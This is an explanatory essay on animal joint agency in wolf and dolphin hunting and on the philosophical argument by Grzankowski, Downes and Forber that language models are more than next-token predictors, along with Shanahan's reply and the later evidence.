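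Bison are larger and more dangerous than elk. MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, estimated that a lone wolf's attempt to capture an adult bison succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for elk. Success against bison rose with group size up to about eleven wolves, though thresholds from nine to thirteen were also plausible and a model with no levelling off fitted nearly as well. "Capture" here means biting and holding a bison, which often escaped afterwards.

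Downes and colleagues think the difference suggests that wolves hunting bison have at least some elements of joint agency. They add that small groups are much less likely to go after bison than elk, so wolves seem to keep track of how many companions they have. But the bison study measured group success rather than each wolf's effort, so it is only indirect evidence of cooperation. MacNulty's team also had a simpler explanation for the contrast. One more hunter makes little difference against elk but a lot against bison, so joining a bison hunt is worth the risk. A wolf that responded only to its own prospects could behave the same way.

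The dolphin evidence is stronger. Off Hawaii, groups of 16 to 28 spinner dolphins herd fish into a dense patch, form a circle around it and take turns darting in to feed in pairs. Biologists who observed this with sonar found no sign of cheating. Off the Florida Keys, one bottlenose dolphin drives fish towards a waiting line of others. The driver gives a distinctive whistle before it begins, and the dolphins in the line stop making echolocation clicks. This division of roles is hard to explain as several dolphins hunting for themselves in the same place.

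Evolutionary game theory can compare all these cases, but it cannot identify joint agency on its own. Suppose two animals want the same food, and one takes it and the other backs down to avoid a fight. Each has made its best response to the other, yet it would be odd to say they acted together. Requiring human-like thought would exclude this case, but joint agency would then have evolved too late to explain how such thought arose. The three philosophers therefore look for intermediate signs, such as attention to partners' positions, flexible responses and communication.

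Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with great apes, defends the opposing view. He accepts that many animals cooperate strategically, but argues that only humans form a "we" with shared goals and commitments to one another. He thinks early humans developed this ability with partners in activities such as hunting antelope and later extended it to whole cultural groups, and that human morality grew out of it. He can cite experiments in which children coordinated better than chimpanzees when cooperating was risky, because the children communicated more effectively. If chimpanzees, among our closest living relatives, lack the ability, it is reasonable to suspect that something new appeared in the human line.

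Downes, Forber and Shepherd agree that human language, culture and norms are unique, but they doubt that joint agency is a single capacity that appeared all at once. Following another's gaze, remembering a plan and keeping track of partners may each have a separate history, and many primates and some other mammals follow gaze. This is a good reason to study these abilities separately, but it does not refute Tomasello, because a new combination of old abilities could still be uniquely human. The hunts also don't show that a wolf or dolphin feels it owes its partners anything, which is close to what Tomasello means by commitment. To show that, researchers would need to know how an animal treats a partner that abandons the hunt, not just how often the group catches its prey.

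## Why language models are not just next-token predictors

In 2024, Downes, Forber and Alex Grzankowski concluded that there is more to language models than prediction. They addressed the problem that a system that only predicts words might look like one that gives advice, much as a wolf that responds only to its own prospects can look like a member of a team.

### Prediction and fine-tuning

A large language model (LLM) works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Next-token prediction is the training task of giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Developers run the model on huge amounts of text and measure its error at each point, usually as −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. If the text reads "The gardener mowed the lawn" and the model gave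 "lawn" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.61; at 0.8, it is about 0.22. A procedure called gradient descent works out how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would affect the error, then shifts them all slightly to reduce it.

To produce text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A model trained only to predict the next token, known as a base model, continues text but is not necessarily helpful. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore usually train it further, which they call fine-tuning. They may use examples of good answers or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.

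### The view under attack

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) calls people who think that next-token prediction is all an LLM really does "JNPers", for "just next word". Its main example is Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, who wrote that, as "an engineering fact", next-token prediction is what an LLM does.

The paper's first page lists Grzankowski first and marks him as corresponding author. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the names alphabetically, as Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), so the order of names is a poor guide to who contributed what. Shanahan cited the paper in November 2024 as forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, and in 2026 PhilPeople still listed it as forthcoming.

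The JNPers' claim differs from the better-known charge that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which produce sentences without knowing what they mean. A next-word predictor might in principle use meanings, and real parrots copy sounds without predicting anything.

Grzankowski and colleagues first take the reduction further than its supporters do, asking why an LLM isn't just a number cruncher, since its predictions consist of a great deal of linear algebra. They answer that training adjusts the numbers according to how well the system predicts words, which makes it a word predictor too. But if the aim of training determines what the system is, later training with other aims should also count.

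### Play-Doh and WD-40

Their first argument relies on the historical account of function, which says that a thing's function is what selection or design shaped it to do. That function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children started playing with it, the manufacturer began to sell it as a toy, added colours and made moulds for it. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water from machine parts. Although many people use it as a lubricant, there is little evidence that the company has altered the basic product to make it lubricate better.

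The three philosophers conclude that Play-Doh is now a toy, while WD-40 is still a water displacer that happens to lubricate well. Using a thing in a new way doesn't give it a new function unless someone also starts improving it for that use. Developers do this when they fine-tune an LLM, adjusting it until it answers questions to users' satisfaction or writes better medical reports. The LLM therefore gains a new function, as Play-Doh did.

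Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* reports a common objection, that fine-tuning only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. It replies that this confuses levels, because a human being predicts sense data at the level where an AI predicts tokens. The Play-Doh case suggests another answer, that a mechanism can acquire a new function without changing. Play-Doh was much the same stuff when it became a toy, and a fine-tuned model can likewise have a new function while still producing a probability for each token.

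A thing can have a function without performing it well. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, and a chatbot that developers have fine-tuned to give medical advice has that function even if its advice is bad. The argument therefore doesn't show that a chatbot works well, but it does bear on what users may fairly expect of one, which is one reason the philosophers give for caring about the question.

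The argument also does not cover base models. They were trained only to predict the next token, so on the historical account they are next-token predictors, however well they answer questions. WD-40 is similar, since it was made to displace water, whatever else people use it for. Someone could reply that developers choose a base model's training data and design with later uses in mind, and drop designs that work badly. That is a kind of selection, but it makes a weaker case than RLHF does.

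The argument also has an awkward consequence, much like the one about the copy in the swamp. If a base model trained on an unusual collection of text happened to end up with exactly the same internal numbers as a fine-tuned chatbot, the two would respond identically to every question, yet only the chatbot would have the function of answering questions. Finding out what a model is capable of therefore requires a different kind of argument.

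### The gene's-eye view

The second argument is about explanation. It uses a hypothetical pair of systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first is good on who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and bad on how to whisk an egg. Both systems predict the next token, so that alone can't explain the difference. A JNPer can correctly reply that they learned from different text. That explains where the difference came from, but not how either system handles a question that wasn't in its text. Explaining that requires a description of what the system learned.

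Grzankowski and colleagues compare the JNPers to biologists who take the gene's-eye view, which holds that natural selection ultimately acts on genes, not organisms or groups. George Williams set out this view in 1966, and Richard Dawkins popularised it ten years later in *The Selfish Gene*. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* explains that the main reason for the view is that parents pass only their genes to their offspring, while organisms die in every generation.

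The three philosophers object that genes work only as parts of an integrated genome, and that an organism's development also depends on its environment and on how its parts are arranged in space. They prefer the philosopher of biology David Hull's distinction between replicators, which are copied and are usually genes, and interactors, which deal with the world and are usually organisms. The success or failure of interactors determines which replicators get copied. In the mown lawn, genes for flowering low become common because the plants that carry them escape the mower. A biologist who ignored the plants could record this change but would struggle to explain it.

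In the comparison, tokens correspond to replicators, and sentences and paragraphs to interactors. The philosophers accept that an LLM assembles a paragraph by next-token prediction. They suspect that both kinds of reductionist make the same mistake of thinking that explaining how something gets built explains everything about it.

They find evidence of further structure in attention, the part of a model that lets it use many earlier tokens at once. After the words "The dandelions beside the old shed", the right verb is "are", because "dandelions", five words earlier, is plural. A system that considered only the last word would expect a singular verb such as "is". A model that reliably gets this right has learned something about how words in a sentence depend on one another, and to write good paragraphs it must learn such relations over much longer distances. The philosophers therefore call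 LLMs "token network mapping devices" as well as predictors. They also cite 2024 research in which the AI company Anthropic identified features inside one of its models that correspond to concepts.

A JNPer could accept all of this and say that the network of relations is simply how the model predicts so well. The philosophers agree, so the remaining dispute is over the word "just", and whether an explanation needs to mention more than prediction.

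### Selfish genes as a test of the analogy

The paper reports general agreement that the gene's-eye view no longer provides sufficient explanations. This overstates the case, as the paper's example of selfish genetic elements shows. These are stretches of DNA that promote their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if they harm the organism or do nothing for it. In one species of fruit fly, an element called Segregation Distorter kills sperm that carry a susceptible version of another stretch of DNA.

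Such an element can spread even if it reduces the number of offspring a male has. Suppose a male would normally father 100 offspring, and 50 of them would inherit a given copy of a gene. A selfish element that destroys sperm that lack it reduces his offspring to 90, but 90 per cent of those inherit the element, so it reaches 81 offspring instead of 50.

The three philosophers think cases like this show that biologists must follow selection at two levels, because the element gains while the genome as a whole suffers. Defenders of the gene's-eye view count the same cases as its great success. Ågren and Clark (2018) write in *Selfish genetic elements* that the study of these elements "benefited greatly" from the view, because thinking of genes as competitors makes it easier to see that the genes in one organism can have different fates. Two papers in *Nature* in 1980 used this reasoning to argue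 that much DNA persists without helping its carriers. Selfish elements that can move around the genome make up 30 to 80 per cent of the DNA of many animals and plants.

Ågren and Clark also describe the gene's-eye view as already involving both replicators and "vehicles", another word for interactors. If so, Hull's distinction fits within that view, and the three philosophers have described their opponents' position too narrowly. They refer readers to a 2021 book by Ågren for the view's problems, but Ågren does not oppose it. In *Selfish Genetic Elements and the Gene's-Eye View of Evolution* (2016), he recommended keeping several perspectives, since different models highlight different aspects of how selfish genetic elements evolve.

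The analogy survives in a weaker form. If the gene's-eye view is one useful perspective among several, the token's-eye view may be one too, and it would then be wrong to say that models "just" predict tokens. The token's-eye view does help explain some errors. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", and *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), which neither Forber nor Downes co-wrote, traces the error to tokens. A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. Anyone who thought of the model only as a question answerer would find it baffling that it could write an essay but not count three letters in a word.

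### Learning and natural selection

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also claim a "deep formal connection" between reinforcement learning and evolution. They describe it only in words, but a small calculation can illustrate it. Suppose a population contains two types in equal shares, with payoffs of 2 and 1. Under the step-by-step replicator dynamics that Forber and Smead used, the share of the type with the higher payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.89.

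Now suppose a single learner has two responses with the same payoffs as the two types, and picks each with a probability proportional to its learning weight. Both weights start at 1, and every round multiplies each weight by its payoff, so they become 2 and 1, then 4 and 1, then 8 and 1. The probability of picking the better response is again 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89. The arithmetic is identical, although the numbers now describe how likely a response is instead of how common a type is.

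The match is looser if the learner tries one response at a time, as in the philosophers' model. Suppose it adds the payoff to the weight of the response it tried. After one round, its chance of picking the better response is 3/4 if it tried that one first and 1/3 if it tried the other, or about 0.54 on average. The learner still tends to improve, but more slowly, and luck affects the result much as drift does in a small population.

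The initial training of an LLM fits the comparison less well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes current models as trained by minimising cross-entropy, which is the average of the −ln p errors. The text supplies the right token every time, and gradient descent adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. The model doesn't try out a token and collect a reward. The three philosophers mention gradient descent in their first sentence, but later they write of reinforcement learning "targeted on next token prediction", which conflates the two. Another difference is that in the replicator dynamics each type has its own share, whereas an LLM uses the same internal numbers for everything, so making one answer more probable can also change its answers to unrelated questions.

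RLHF fits the analogy with selection better. A person judges a whole answer, and training then makes the tokens in answers of that kind more or less probable. The judge acts on the answer as a whole, as the mower does on the dandelion, so the answer plausibly counts as an interactor. No finished answer plays that role when a model only learns to predict existing text. The analogy, like the Play-Doh argument, is therefore most convincing for fine-tuned models. The point about learned structure doesn't depend on the analogy and applies to base models too.

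### Shanahan's reply

Shanahan (2024) denied holding the view that the paper attributed to him. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he wrote that he had never meant to endorse reductionism and wished he had chosen his words more carefully. For example, he had written that many tasks demanding intelligence in humans "can be reduced to next-token prediction", and now thought "cast as" would have been better than "reduced to".

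Shanahan explained that he is interested in how people should use words, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Strictly speaking, an LLM is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one, and it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Shanahan finds it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. He is still reluctant to say this of a simple chatbot, because it cannot go and check whether a pot is full of water and report back. Systems that can see images, use tools or control a robot are more like the creatures for which people developed the word "belief".

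The reply removes the paper's main example of a JNPer, but other people hold the view. *Six misconceptions about large language models* lists it first. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff criticise "Justaism", the habit of dismissing LLMs as "just" something simple without specifying what they lack.

Shanahan also considers it confusing to use "LLM" loosely, as the three philosophers do when they write of "an LLM like ChatGPT", which could mean the whole system or the trained network inside it. The whole system obviously does more than predict tokens, since it also has to choose among them and take turns with a user. The philosophers' conclusion is more interesting, and harder to establish, if it is about the trained network.

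### Later evidence and open questions

Research on trained networks has since given the second argument more support. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) brings together findings from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a model performs internally. It concludes that the training objective reveals little about how models meet it, and that training on next-token prediction can produce surprisingly sophisticated mechanisms. This weakens the JNPers' position, but it also makes the Play-Doh argument less important. If prediction alone can produce such mechanisms, a base model may have rich internal structure without acquiring a second function.

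*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) asks whether next-token prediction is enough for a model to learn concepts that humans can interpret. Its mathematical analysis supports the idea that LLMs reproduce human-like abstractions. Both sides can cite this theoretical work in their favor. Someone who thinks LLMs are just next-token predictors may say that prediction was sufficient all along, but a process can be enough to produce something without being enough to explain how it works. Natural selection was enough to produce hearts, for example, but physiologists still have to study how hearts pump blood.

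The 2024 paper takes no position on whether LLMs grasp meaning. It says only that a model has "possibly" learned some semantic structure along with syntax. According to the paper, much of that debate will probably depend on distributional semantics, the theory that a word's meaning comes from the words it appears with. Someone who accepts the theory will find it fairly easy to conclude that an LLM grasps meaning, because LLMs learn patterns of words.

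The paper also doesn't argue that LLMs are dangerous, but it does remark that if AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could threaten humanity's existence or deserve blame for biased outputs. The claim about threatening humanity is doubtful. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that a model connected to tools can use next-token prediction to choose actions, with the results feeding back into its next predictions. One such system, GeneGPT, scored 0.83 on a genomics test by querying online databases, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A predictor with access to the right tools could also do harm.

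Grzankowski has since gone further than the 2024 paper. *Deflating Deflationism*, written with Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street, defends attributing beliefs and desires to LLMs under some conditions, but urges more caution about consciousness. The four argue that an explanation in terms of token prediction need not rule out one in terms of beliefs, just as an account of someone's neurons need not rule out an account of their reasons. This fits well with the 2024 argument, but a reader could accept everything in the earlier paper and still deny that any LLM has beliefs.
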